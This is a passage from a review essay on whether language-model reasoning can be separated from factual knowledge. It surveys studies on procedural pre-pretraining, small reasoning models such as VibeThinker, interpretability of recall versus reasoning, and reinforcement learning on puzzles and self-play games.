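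The two strongest models succeeded by turning the unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. On one problem, Opus first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, and it failed. Opus then wrote a Python program to track the memory cells and generate the Brainfuck. The generated program was 24,500 characters long and passed every test. Nobody had suggested this strategy, and a good human programmer might well do the same. The strategy shows flexible reasoning, but it depends on already knowing a language such as Python very well. When the researchers made the two models write all the Brainfuck themselves, each solved only about a third of the Brainfuck problems.

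Weaker models needed more than to be told the strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems after Sharma and colleagues described the strategy to it, but solved 64 when they gave it some working Python functions to build on. With the same functions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 4 to only 7. Sonnet could evidently reason with these tools but couldn't write them itself, so a little extra know-how helped it a great deal.

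Byrnes proposed testing a language that had never appeared on the internet, and none of these tests quite does that. Brainfuck is obscure, but about 2,000 projects on GitHub are labelled with its name. Researchers have also tested languages that people use for real work, such as FORM, which physicists use for very long algebraic calculations. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for any of 100 FORM tasks. The best model solved 46.9% of a different set, in which the problems were more like ordinary symbolic programming. The zero on the first set is unsurprising, since nobody can work out a language's vocabulary by reasoning alone.

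Models can make up for some of this missing knowledge while they work. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent that learned Cangjie, a programming language developed by Huawei, by exploring its documentation and testing small pieces of code. It did much better than models given extra training on Cangjie or relevant retrieved passages. The result covers only one well-documented language, but it suggests that a model that can investigate needs to know less in advance.

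### The cognitive core

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wants to take this much further. His "cognitive core", the stripped-down model that Mowshowitz had doubts about, would have only a few billion parameters, according to *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, and would look up most facts. He guessed in a podcast remark, quoted by the company Solenya, that in 20 years people could have a productive conversation with a model of only a billion parameters. The model might have to look up facts, but it would recognize when it needed to.

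Karpathy doesn't expect developers to create small reasoning models by teaching reasoning before knowledge. In a 2024 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he said that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He argued that models therefore have to get larger before they can get smaller, because developers need large models to rewrite the data into a better form for teaching small ones. If he is right, a model can reason without knowing most of the facts, but only after another model has learned them. That would make reasoning separable from knowledge, but it would give little support to the claim that an AI can become more intelligent before it learns any task.

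The software engineer Sean Goedecke says people want such a model because it could run on a phone all day at almost no cost, and because using a short summary from a search is far cheaper than using a model large enough to know the same facts. He also gives the main objection, that good reasoning may require a lot of background knowledge. For instance, a model that had never learned that medicines can interact might not look up whether two of them do.

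The best support for the idea so far comes from small models trained heavily on mathematics and programming. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. The table compares it with other models on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for school pupils, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The developers measured VibeThinker's scores themselves and took most of the others from published reports.

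| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 76.2 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 73.6 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not published | 91.7 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker matches a model more than 200 times its size at competition mathematics but is well behind it on science. Phi4-Reasoning-Plus has the opposite profile, so a model can be strong in one ability without being equally strong in the other. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning about problems with checkable answers compresses into few parameters, while broad knowledge doesn't, because every extra fact takes up room. However, size can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger than VibeThinker and does noticeably better on science, so the developer's choice of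 training data also matters.

These scores also probably do not measure reasoning in general. School mathematics draws on a fairly short list of theorems and techniques, and a small model can store all of them. VibeThinker also passed 123 of 128 attempts at recent programming-contest problems, compared with 111 for Claude Opus 4.6, but few people would conclude that VibeThinker is more intelligent. Its scores may instead reflect excellent knowledge of two compact subjects.

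VibeThinker's training follows Karpathy's staircase much more closely than Han's plan. Its developers started with a small model already pretrained on text and code. They had stronger models write several solutions to each problem, kept the ones that passed checks, and trained VibeThinker to imitate them. After that, they used reinforcement learning on mathematics, then programming, then science. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that an earlier version, with 1.5 billion parameters, cost under $8,000 to develop. The cost was this low because other people had paid for the pretraining.

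The developers tested VibeThinker on science questions without letting it look anything up, so they tested only half of Karpathy's idea. If access to a search engine closed most of the gap on GPQA-Diamond, that would be strong evidence for a cognitive core. If the model searched for the wrong things or misunderstood what it found, Goedecke's objection would look right.

*Thinking as Compression* (2026) comes closer to testing reasoning over supplied facts. One model condensed the source material for a question, and a second model with 8 billion parameters answered using the condensed version. Increasing the first model from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters clearly improved the answers, but increasing it to 14 billion added little. A few billion parameters may therefore be enough to find what matters in a text. However, the second model stayed the same throughout and may have limited the gains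 from a larger first model. Picking out relevant facts is also easier than working out what follows from them.

### Knowing how

Han and colleagues discuss the view that reasoning and knowledge are too mixed to separate. For example, suppose a man's coffee is unbearably hot and he wants to pour it into another cup. Most people would expect him to choose porcelain over metal, but it is hard to say whether they infer this or just remember what people do. Han and colleagues reply that an agent can sensibly store conclusions it often needs, as long as it can also reason without them.

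A harder problem for their view is that models may learn how to reason from their training documents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The most influential documents for a factual question often contained the answer, and they differed from one question to the next. For a mathematical question, such as finding the slope of a line, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer but tended to show the method, for example as a formula or code. The same documents also influenced answers to other questions of that kind.

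This is evidence that reasoning can be separated from recalling facts, but not from knowing methods. The models weren't simply looking up answers to the mathematical questions, but they had learned their methods from people who wrote them down. Knowing how to find a slope is still knowledge, even though it applies to endlessly many lines. A reasoning core would either have to discover such methods for itself or have already learned a good deal of mathematics.

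The methods inside a model may also be less general than they look. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Nikankin and colleagues found that language models doing sums without writing out any steps combine many simple rules, rather than following a single procedure like the one children learn at school. Individual units in the network responded to simple patterns in the numbers, and the right answer was usually the one that most of them favoured. For 47 + 36, one unit might favour answers in the eighties and another answers that end in 3, which together pick out 83.

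Hanson could reasonably cite this finding as a small example of a mind made from many narrow tools. But one short learning procedure produced all those rules, so the finding doesn't count against the simplicity claim. It is a bigger problem for the idea that reasoning can be separated from knowledge, because rules about particular numbers are hard to distinguish from facts about them. Models that write out their working may depend less on such rules, since each step can be much simpler.

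### Where facts and reasoning sit in a network

If reasoning and recall used different parts of a network, engineers might be able to keep one and remove the other. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism moves information between words, and a *feed-forward network* then processes each word separately. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the feed-forward networks in the lower and middle layers store many facts. Researchers have edited these networks to change a model's answers, for example so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Other studies found that the upper layers matter most for arithmetic and for reasoning in several steps. The paper treats this division as a hypothesis to test and doesn't claim that each ability has a fixed location.

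*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) predicts that if recall and reasoning are separate, disrupting the parts of a model used for recall should make it worse at retrieving facts but leave its reasoning intact, and disrupting the parts used for reasoning should do the reverse. Such selective disruption is difficult if a model keeps its facts in many places at once, as *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes. Damage to one site might do little, because the model could still retrieve the fact through another.

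Reasoning also helps recall. A person trying to remember who won a tournament in 2003 may succeed by first thinking of who won in 2002 and 2004. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found a similar effect in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers collected the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning about a question, removed statements that gave its final answer, and gave the rest back to it. This helped the model recall the answer even with its reasoning switched off. A test of factual knowledge therefore partly measures how well a model searches its memory, and VibeThinker's weakness on science questions could come partly from poor search as well as missing knowledge.

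The most direct attempt to remove a model's knowledge while preserving its reasoning suggests that the two can be partly separated. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo and colleagues kept the components of a model's weights that mattered to many different texts and removed those that mattered to only a few. The edited model became much worse at reciting its training data and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage it was given. It also became worse at arithmetic, as one would expect if models do sums with many narrow rules.

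This resembles a cognitive core made by removing knowledge from a trained model. It meets one of the conditions for separability fairly well, since the model could still reason after losing many of its facts. But it had learned to reason from the same text it learned those facts from. The result shows that a model can do without some of its knowledge once it has learned to reason, which is much easier than learning to reason without that knowledge.

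## Can a model learn to reason from meaningless data before it learns language?

Merullo and colleagues removed facts from a model that had already learned to reason by reading. To test whether reasoning can come before language, researchers must train a new network on data that contains no facts. Several groups now do this with *procedural data*, meaningless sequences that a short program generates. They briefly train a network on these sequences, then train it on language or code as usual. They call the first stage *procedural pretraining* or "pre-pretraining".

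The idea is close to the proposal by Han and colleagues, except that the network learns to predict the next token instead of learning from rewards. If it then learns language faster than an identical network that skipped the meaningless data, the improvement can't come from prior knowledge about the world.

### What the sequences look like

Most of these examples come from Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, and the last one follows a rule they used.

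| Kind of data | Example |
|---|---|
| Nested brackets | ( [ { } ] ) |
| Interleaved brackets | ( [ { ] ) } |
| Stack operations | 1 2 3 P → 2 1 |
| Removing duplicates | 1 2 2 → 1 2 |
| Union of two lists | 1 2 and 2 3 → 1 2 3 |
| Cellular automaton | 00010 → 00110 → 01110 → 11010 |

A stack works like a pile of plates. Each number goes on top, P removes the top one, and the network has to list what is left from the top down. In the cellular automaton, every cell in a row changes at once according to its neighbours. Under this particular rule, a 0 copies the cell to its right, and a 1 stays the same unless both its neighbours are also 1. (The row wraps round, so the last cell is next to the first.)

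A typical experiment has four steps.

1. Start with random weights.
2. Train the network to predict the next token of the procedural data, or only the part after the arrow.
3. Replace the token embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network. Eight kinds of bracket symbol have nothing to do with 50,000 pieces of English words, so the new embeddings start out random. The rest of the network keeps its weights.
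4. Train the whole network on language or code, and compare it with one that skipped steps 2 and 3.

### From brackets to random programs

The first experiments of this kind were more about language than intelligence. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces them to Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky, who reported in 2020 and 2023 that training on music, code or artificial languages could help a network learn a human language. Brackets were a natural choice because they nest inside each other, as parts of sentences do. In "the dog that the cats chased was tired", for example, "was" has to agree with "dog", although "cats" is nearer.

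In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Michael Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model on brackets before language. The best version used 128 kinds of bracket, which could interleave. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reports that this first stage lowered the model's perplexity by about 2% after 1.6 billion tokens of language. A perplexity of 15 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose between 15 equally likely ones.

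Other researchers started from Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that considers every possible program. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of randomly chosen programs to teach them to imitate this predictor. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), Peter Bloem generated data by passing random symbols through neural networks with random weights. Purely random symbols contain nothing to learn, but this computation gives them patterns. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained on Bloem's data learned later tasks faster.

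Training on random programs is more ambitious than training on bracket sequences, which teach one kind of structure. A random program could produce almost any pattern, so a network that learned to predict the output of many such programs might learn something useful for every subject. Most recent experiments instead use a few simple tasks that the researchers chose, or cellular automata with random rules.

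### What meaningless data teach a small network

Jiang and colleagues first used tiny two-layer networks so that they could repeat each experiment ten times. In one test, the network was given 30 pairs of symbols, then the first symbol of one pair, and had to produce the second. A network with no first stage was right 11% of the time, while one first trained on nested brackets of four kinds was right 98% of the time.

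A closing bracket has to match an opening one that may be far back in the sequence, so it makes sense that a network trained on brackets would learn to look back for a particular symbol. Jiang and colleagues also tested several less interesting explanations.

- **Exposure to the symbols alone.** They shuffled the symbols within each procedural sequence, which kept their frequencies but destroyed the pattern. The average result was no better than with no first stage on four of the five tests, and only slightly better on multiplication.
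- **Better-sized weights.** Training might simply have moved the weights into a range that makes later learning easier. When the researchers shuffled the trained weights within each layer, most of the benefit disappeared, except for some of the improvement in sorting.
- **More focused attention.** The trained networks had some attention heads (the parts that select which earlier tokens to use) that concentrated on very few tokens. Forcing an untrained network's heads to concentrate just as much didn't reproduce the improvement.

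These controls are good evidence that the network learned something specific from the patterns. But what it learned often made other tasks harder. One test was adding two ten-digit numbers written backwards, so that the network could carry digits in the order it wrote them. Networks with no first stage averaged 76.4%, while those that had first learned to remove duplicates averaged 44.6%. Scores without the first stage varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 23 points, but a 32-point drop in the average of ten runs is unlikely to be chance.

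The harm is even clearer in sorting. Networks with no first stage scored 83% on sorting ten numbers. Networks that first learned to find the union of two lists scored only 17%, and four of the other kinds of data reduced the score to about 20%. Ten thousand further training steps on sorting did not reverse the drop. An early stage that improves general reasoning shouldn't make a network so much worse at a task as simple as sorting.

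The researchers avoided some of the harm by keeping only part of each trained network. They combined the attention layers from a network that had learned to remove duplicates with the feed-forward layers from one that had learned a cellular automaton. The combined network averaged 89% across recall, sorting and the two kinds of addition, compared with 57% for a network with random weights. But the researchers chose the parts after seeing which tasks each one helped, which a developer who didn't know the later tasks couldn't do.

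### Learning language from less text

Jiang and colleagues then trained larger networks, with 124 million parameters, on ordinary data. A small amount of procedural data allowed the networks to reach the same loss (average prediction error) with much less language, code or mathematics.

| Ordinary data | Amount without a first stage | Procedural tokens | Share of ordinary data still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
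| Web text | 655 million tokens | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Code | 1 billion tokens | 2.1 million | 67% |
| School-style mathematics problems | 1.6 billion tokens | 10.4 million | 86% |

For web text, the network needed about 360 million tokens instead of 655 million. The 2.1 million procedural tokens therefore replaced about 295 million tokens of human-written text, or about 140 for each procedural token.

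An ideal learner would gain almost nothing from the output of such a short program, so the lists probably help by teaching a real network useful computations. One may be finding where a word appeared earlier and copying what followed it, which the network can learn on lists before it has to handle 50,000 different tokens. But when the task was removing duplicates or finding unions, networks that had learned it moderately well later did better on web text than those that had learned it very well.

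Lee and colleagues wanted data with more variety. They used a 12-by-12 grid in which every cell has one of ten states. A small neural network with random weights determines each cell's next state from the current states of that cell and its neighbours. Every sequence comes from a new random network, so the language model can't memorise one rule and has to work out the current rule from the grids so far to predict the next grid.

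Many random rules produce sequences that are too simple, because the grid soon stops changing. So the researchers compressed each sequence with gzip, an ordinary program for making files smaller, and kept only those whose compressed size was at least half the original. They trained on 164 million tokens of these sequences, which a normal processor could generate within minutes.

The first stage lowered perplexity by 4–6% in the main experiments, which covered web text, mathematics and code. The models had 400 million to 3 billion parameters and reached the ordinary model's final perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. Perplexity fell by 8.6% in the best model with 400 million parameters.

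The best level of complexity depended on what the model would learn next. The most complex sequences worked best for web text. For code, sequences that gzip could shrink to 30–40% of their original size worked best, and gzip shrank the code itself to about 32%. This is useful for anyone training a model for one purpose, but it counts against the idea of a single best way to make a model more intelligent before its developers know what it will learn.

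Lee and colleagues also found that a first stage of training on the automata worked better than one on ordinary text, even with ten times as much text. However, the comparison may have put the text at a disadvantage. Researchers usually reset the optimiser's memory and start a new learning-rate schedule between the two stages. Stern and colleagues found that this reset makes the result worse when both stages use ordinary text, and they recommend training on the text without interruption.

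Better predictions also led to only small improvements in reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models with a first stage solved 37.9% given 32 attempts at each, compared with 36.6% for ordinary models. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, they did much better with four attempts (36.5% against 25.9%) but no better with one. These models are weak, so the results can't show how the method would affect a strong one.

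### Following a chain of facts

A model can also improve at a particular kind of reasoning without improving at predicting text. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, trained small models on stack operations, then on educational web pages, and finally on questions that require several facts. For example, to say where a film's director was born, a model must first identify the director and then find their birthplace.

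The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. On the MuSiQue question set, the first stage raised the score of a model with 135 million parameters from 38.1 to 42.0. The first stage did not make models better at predicting text, and the 360-million-parameter models that had it were slightly worse.

The gains were limited to chains in which each step needs the answer to the previous one, with no consistent benefit for questions that compare or combine separate facts, such as which of two people was born first. The results of a controlled test were consistent with this. Models were given a list, in random order, of which symbol followed which in a circle of ten, and had to name the symbol a given number of steps ahead, up to four. Models that had learned stack operations became nearly perfect at every distance, while ordinary models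 still made mistakes at four steps.

The benefit disappeared when Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue, in which the first number to arrive is the first to leave. After "1 2 3 P", a stack contains 2 and 1, but a queue contains 2 and 3. Models that practised with queues did worse on the questions than models that started from random weights, although both groups predicted text about equally well.

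The researchers don't explain why queues were worse, but it may be because a queue allows a shortcut. After five removals, the first five numbers are gone, so the model only has to count. With a stack, it has to match each removal to the latest number still in the stack, much like matching brackets. In another version, the model had to list the stack's contents in a random order, and much of the benefit remained. This is consistent with the matching being more important than the order of the answer.

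The timing mattered too. The table gives F1 scores for the smaller models on all three sets of questions.

| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 38.1 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| Stack operations, then language | 42.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| Language, then stack operations | 37.9 | 40.6 | 50.0 |

The last row shows the best of three learning rates. Training partway through the language stage helped, but less than training at the start. Models with an early stage kept their advantage at every point the researchers checked, through billions of tokens of language.

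This supports the claim that order matters more directly than faster learning does, because the same exercises helped only if they came before or during language training. But the test of giving the exercises after language training is less convincing than it looks. At the highest learning rate, the stack exercises reduced the MuSiQue score to 23.6, presumably by damaging what the model had learned from text. At the lowest rate, they had little effect, perhaps partly because the model hadn't learned much from them. Mixing the exercises with text at the end might avoid both problems.

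The gains are also small and come from small models. The larger model did not improve on 2WikiMultihopQA, and the researchers trained it only once with each method because of the cost.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Stern and colleagues give the strongest reasons for doubt. They repeated the experiment with cellular automata and at first got a similar result, with a perplexity 5.4% lower. Then they chose random token embeddings with values about 50 times smaller. Both models improved, but the ordinary one improved more, and the difference disappeared.

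Achieving this did not require teaching the ordinary model anything. The earlier experiments may therefore have compared a prepared model with one that started from unnecessarily bad random weights. Lee and colleagues had tried other starting weights without much success, but they had not tried this change.

Stern and colleagues also tested models with 336 million parameters, using the starting weights that worked best for each method. Brackets and cellular automata still helped when the models had only 50 or 100 million tokens of language, but the advantage was gone by one billion. Procedural data could therefore benefit a model that had to learn from as little language as a child hears, but developers of large models have far more text than that.

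In the remaining experiments, the first stage used part of a fixed computing budget instead of adding to it. It never gave a lower loss than spending the whole budget on ordinary text, even when the models trained repeatedly on only 100 million tokens of text. The result was the same for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. The prepared models had a few advantages on other tests, but only at the smallest budget.

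Stern and colleagues gave procedural data at least 1% of the training budget, while Jiang and colleagues gave it 0.3% of tokens in their web-text experiments. This difference probably doesn't explain why their results conflict, because if the first stage made nearly half the text unnecessary, losing 1% of the budget would hardly matter. A better objection is that Stern and colleagues didn't test list unions, duplicate removal or stack operations, so nobody has yet shown that the benefits of training on those tasks also disappear with better starting weights.

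Stern and colleagues describe another attempt to repeat the work, a 2026 study by Riazhskykh and colleagues. It reproduced the benefit of brackets under the original conditions, but not consistently when the researchers changed the model's size, the way it split text into tokens or the language it learned.

Larger experiments have been more encouraging. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and tested them on ten benchmarks, including reading comprehension and science questions. Training first on interleaved brackets raised the average score by 0.8 points for the smallest models, 1.4 for those with 1 billion parameters and 1.3 for those with 3 billion. At 3 billion parameters, it also saved at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary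 training. The one comparison at 7 billion parameters also favoured brackets.

An equally long first stage of ordinary text made little difference, so the gain probably didn't come from the extra training steps. But models trained on a mixture with many academic papers didn't benefit at either 1 or 3 billion parameters. The researchers ran most of the experiments only once, and they didn't test whether better starting weights would have helped the ordinary models.

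Formal logic may prepare a model for language better than brackets do. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), Cheng, Aletras and Valentino first trained models on derivations, in which each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In runs of up to 100 billion tokens, these models reached 80% on language tests with 36 billion fewer tokens than ordinary models. With about a third of their weights removed, they still did no worse than an ordinary model with all its weights. But logic is less meaningless than brackets, since statements about "every" and "some" have obvious counterparts in English.

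Both sides could be partly right, because they mostly measured different things. Stern and colleagues mainly measured how well models predict text, while Yamaguchi and colleagues report better benchmark scores without claiming better prediction. Shinnick and colleagues carefully tuned their ordinary model and, like Stern and colleagues, found no improvement in prediction. They found a benefit only when they tested chains of facts. If this explanation is right, procedural data may make a well-trained model better at a few things that average prediction hardly measures, but they don't make it learn language faster.

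The groups still disagree about what happens to the early learning. Stern and colleagues found that models forget the procedural tasks once they start on language. Mixing the tasks in throughout training prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve prediction, and they conclude that putting all the procedural data first is a poor way to use it. Shinnick and colleagues recommend putting it first. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model could lose the ability to list the contents of a stack but keep some internal machinery that it now uses for sentences.

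### Does the saving grow?

The table compares how much data an ordinary model and a prepared one need to do equally well. If the first stage produced a better learner in the strong sense, it would save more data as the target became harder.

| Experiment | Parameters | Language data | How many times as much data the ordinary model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, list unions and similar tasks | 124 million | 655 million tokens | 1.8 |
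| Jiang and colleagues, list unions | 1.3 billion | 6.6 billion tokens | 1.5 |
| Lee and colleagues, cellular automata | 1.6 billion | 32 billion tokens | 1.3 |
| Lee and colleagues, cellular automata | 3 billion | 98 billion tokens | 1.6 |
| Stern and colleagues, better starting weights | 336 million | 1 billion tokens | No advantage |

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the larger model saved a smaller share of both web text and code than the small one. For code, the share fell from 33% to 25%. But the larger model saved more web text in total, about 2.1 billion tokens compared with 295 million, so the first stage did more than replace a fixed number of tokens. The cause of the change is unclear from this comparison, because the researchers increased model size, the amount of text and the number of procedural tokens together.

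Lee and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with a saving that was larger for the bigger model and grew as that model trained. The improvement in perplexity stayed at about 6%, a difference of about 0.06 in the loss. A constant difference in loss amounts to a growing saving in text, because each further reduction takes more text than the last. If the saving had been fixed, the difference would have shrunk as both models approached their limits.

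This is the best evidence that the saving from procedural data grows, but it comes from one collection of text and from measurements taken partway through training, when the learning rate was still changing. Training separate models from start to finish on different amounts of text would give a clearer answer. Each model would also need the best starting weights for its run, since the choice of weights might otherwise explain the whole difference.

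These measurements all show how much text a model needs to predict more text of the same kind well, not how quickly it learns unfamiliar tasks, so none of them quite tests the order claim.

### General reasoning or a few useful mechanisms

Models trained on procedural data seem to learn mechanisms for handling sequences. Lee and colleagues looked for *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. If a story has mentioned Anna Petrova, such a head helps the model predict "Petrova" the next time "Anna" appears. Models trained on cellular automata had 22 times as many heads that behaved this way as models with random weights.

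A mechanism like this works for Russian novels, computer programs and lists of chemicals, so it is general in one sense. It could also help a model follow a chain of facts by finding one name, reading what comes after it and then searching for that. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that only exercises that made models better at retrieving something from much earlier in a text improved benchmark scores. Better grammar didn't reliably accompany the better scores, although Hu and colleagues had thought that brackets taught models about grammar.

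However, finding things in a text is only part of reasoning. A medical student who can always find the right page must still judge which of two diagnoses better fits the patient. Ordinary language models also develop induction heads as they learn from text. Training on meaningless data first may mainly help models develop them earlier, which would explain why the advantage Stern and colleagues found disappeared as the amount of text increased.

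Which layers are useful also depends on the task. Jiang and colleagues got the best results on pure code when they kept only the attention layers from the first stage. For ordinary English, keeping only the feed-forward layers worked better, and reduced the text needed from 55% of the usual amount to 42%. Lee and colleagues found that the attention layers mattered most for both code and English, and that keeping the feed-forward layers made their models worse at web text. Both groups could be right, since they used different procedural data, but these differences would be surprising if every exercise strengthened the same ability to reason.

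Jiang and colleagues suggest that the first stage might eventually be unnecessary, because procedural data come from very short programs and a short formula might set the useful weights directly. Lee and colleagues tried two simple versions of this on a model with 400 million parameters. One used a known formula that imitates the attention patterns of trained models, and the other copied simple statistics from a model that had trained on cellular automata. The two versions gave perplexities of 17.81 and 17.77, only slightly better than the 17.83 from ordinary random weights, while the real first stage reached 16.32. Stern and colleagues' better embeddings are a more successful example, but they improve learning without providing any of the mechanisms that procedural data teach.

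## Does practice on puzzles and games improve reasoning elsewhere?

Procedural pretraining gives a network abstract exercises before it learns language. Other researchers have tried the opposite order, giving puzzles or games to language models already trained on a huge amount of text. These experiments test whether abstract practice improves reasoning in other subjects, which it rarely does in people. They can't show that reasoning can come before knowledge, because the models had the knowledge first. Most of the models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026.

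### Rewards from an automatic checker

Most of the experiments use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the model's answers.

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight, and reasons in words before each one.
2. The program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training makes the answers that did better than the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

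Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, used a common version of this method, which calculates how strongly to encourage an answer with the formula

*A* = (*R* − mean) / standard deviation

where *R* is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

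Puzzles suit this method because a computer can generate as many as researchers want and check the answers. In "knights and knaves" puzzles, for example, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If Ann says "Ben and I are both knaves", she can't be a knight, because her statement would then be false. So she is a knave and her statement is a lie, which means Ben must be a knight.

If practice on puzzles that don't require algebra makes a model better at algebra, the model can't have improved by learning more algebra. It may have become better at reasoning, or it may only have learned to check its work or state its final answer clearly.

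### Better scores in mathematics

Puzzle practice often improves mathematics scores. Li and colleagues used 5,400 knights-and-knaves puzzles to train a 7-billion-parameter *base model*, which had been pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 56.4% to 68.4%. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems instead raised it to 76%, so the puzzles produced about 60% as much improvement.

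In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on seven kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, and its average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 44.5% to 48.2%. But all of the gain came from three small tests, including one with only 30 questions, on which the model got two more right. Its score fell slightly on three of the other four tests. Training only on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house, slightly lowered the average.

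In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 100 programs that generate problems of adjustable difficulty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one category at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9%, and training on games raised it to 45.6%. But on a game the model hadn't practised, training on other games raised its score only from 0% to 3.3%. If the model had mainly learned a general way of solving problems, it would probably have improved more on the new game. It seems more likely that it already knew a good deal of algebra and became better at using it.

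The benefit also depends on the model. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models of about the same size on generated mathematics problems. Scores on a standard mathematics test rose by 9.7 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen but only 1.1 for Meta's Llama.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison between subjects. They trained each copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, then tested it on all four. "Logic" here means knights and knaves, and "puzzles" means a collection of 36 other kinds of puzzle. The table shows the change in percentage points.

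| Training subject | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Logic training improved the model's mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. But only the copy trained on logic became good at logic, finishing at 97.7%, while the other three copies finished between 26% and 33%. Training on other subjects also improved puzzle solving very little.

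Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's pretraining data included plenty of mathematics but few logic problems or puzzles, so almost any practice helped it use the mathematics it had learned. This counts against the idea that the training improved reasoning in general. Logic problems and puzzles require the least knowledge, so a general improvement should have been easiest to see on them.

### Playing games against a copy of itself

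Games can provide practice without any stored answers, because the rules determine who wins. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a three-card game. As in AlphaZero's training, the same model played both sides, so its opponent improved whenever it did. The researchers compared each player's result with the usual result for that side of that game, since moving first is an advantage in noughts and crosses. Without this adjustment, the models gradually stopped reasoning and just stated a move.

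The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which appeared in the training.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% |

The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The last two models, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained only 2 and 1.4 points. Much of the base models' improvement may therefore have come from learning to answer questions properly. Before training, the base model won fewer games of poker and noughts and crosses than a player that moved at random, so it probably often failed to make a legal move.

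Liu and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Practice against an opponent that moved at random didn't improve the test scores, although it would also have rewarded legal moves. Practice against a fixed language model helped at first, but the scores stopped improving once the player found moves that reliably beat that model. When the researchers instead trained the smallest model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model, its average score rose to 39.7%, a gain about half as large as the one from self-play.

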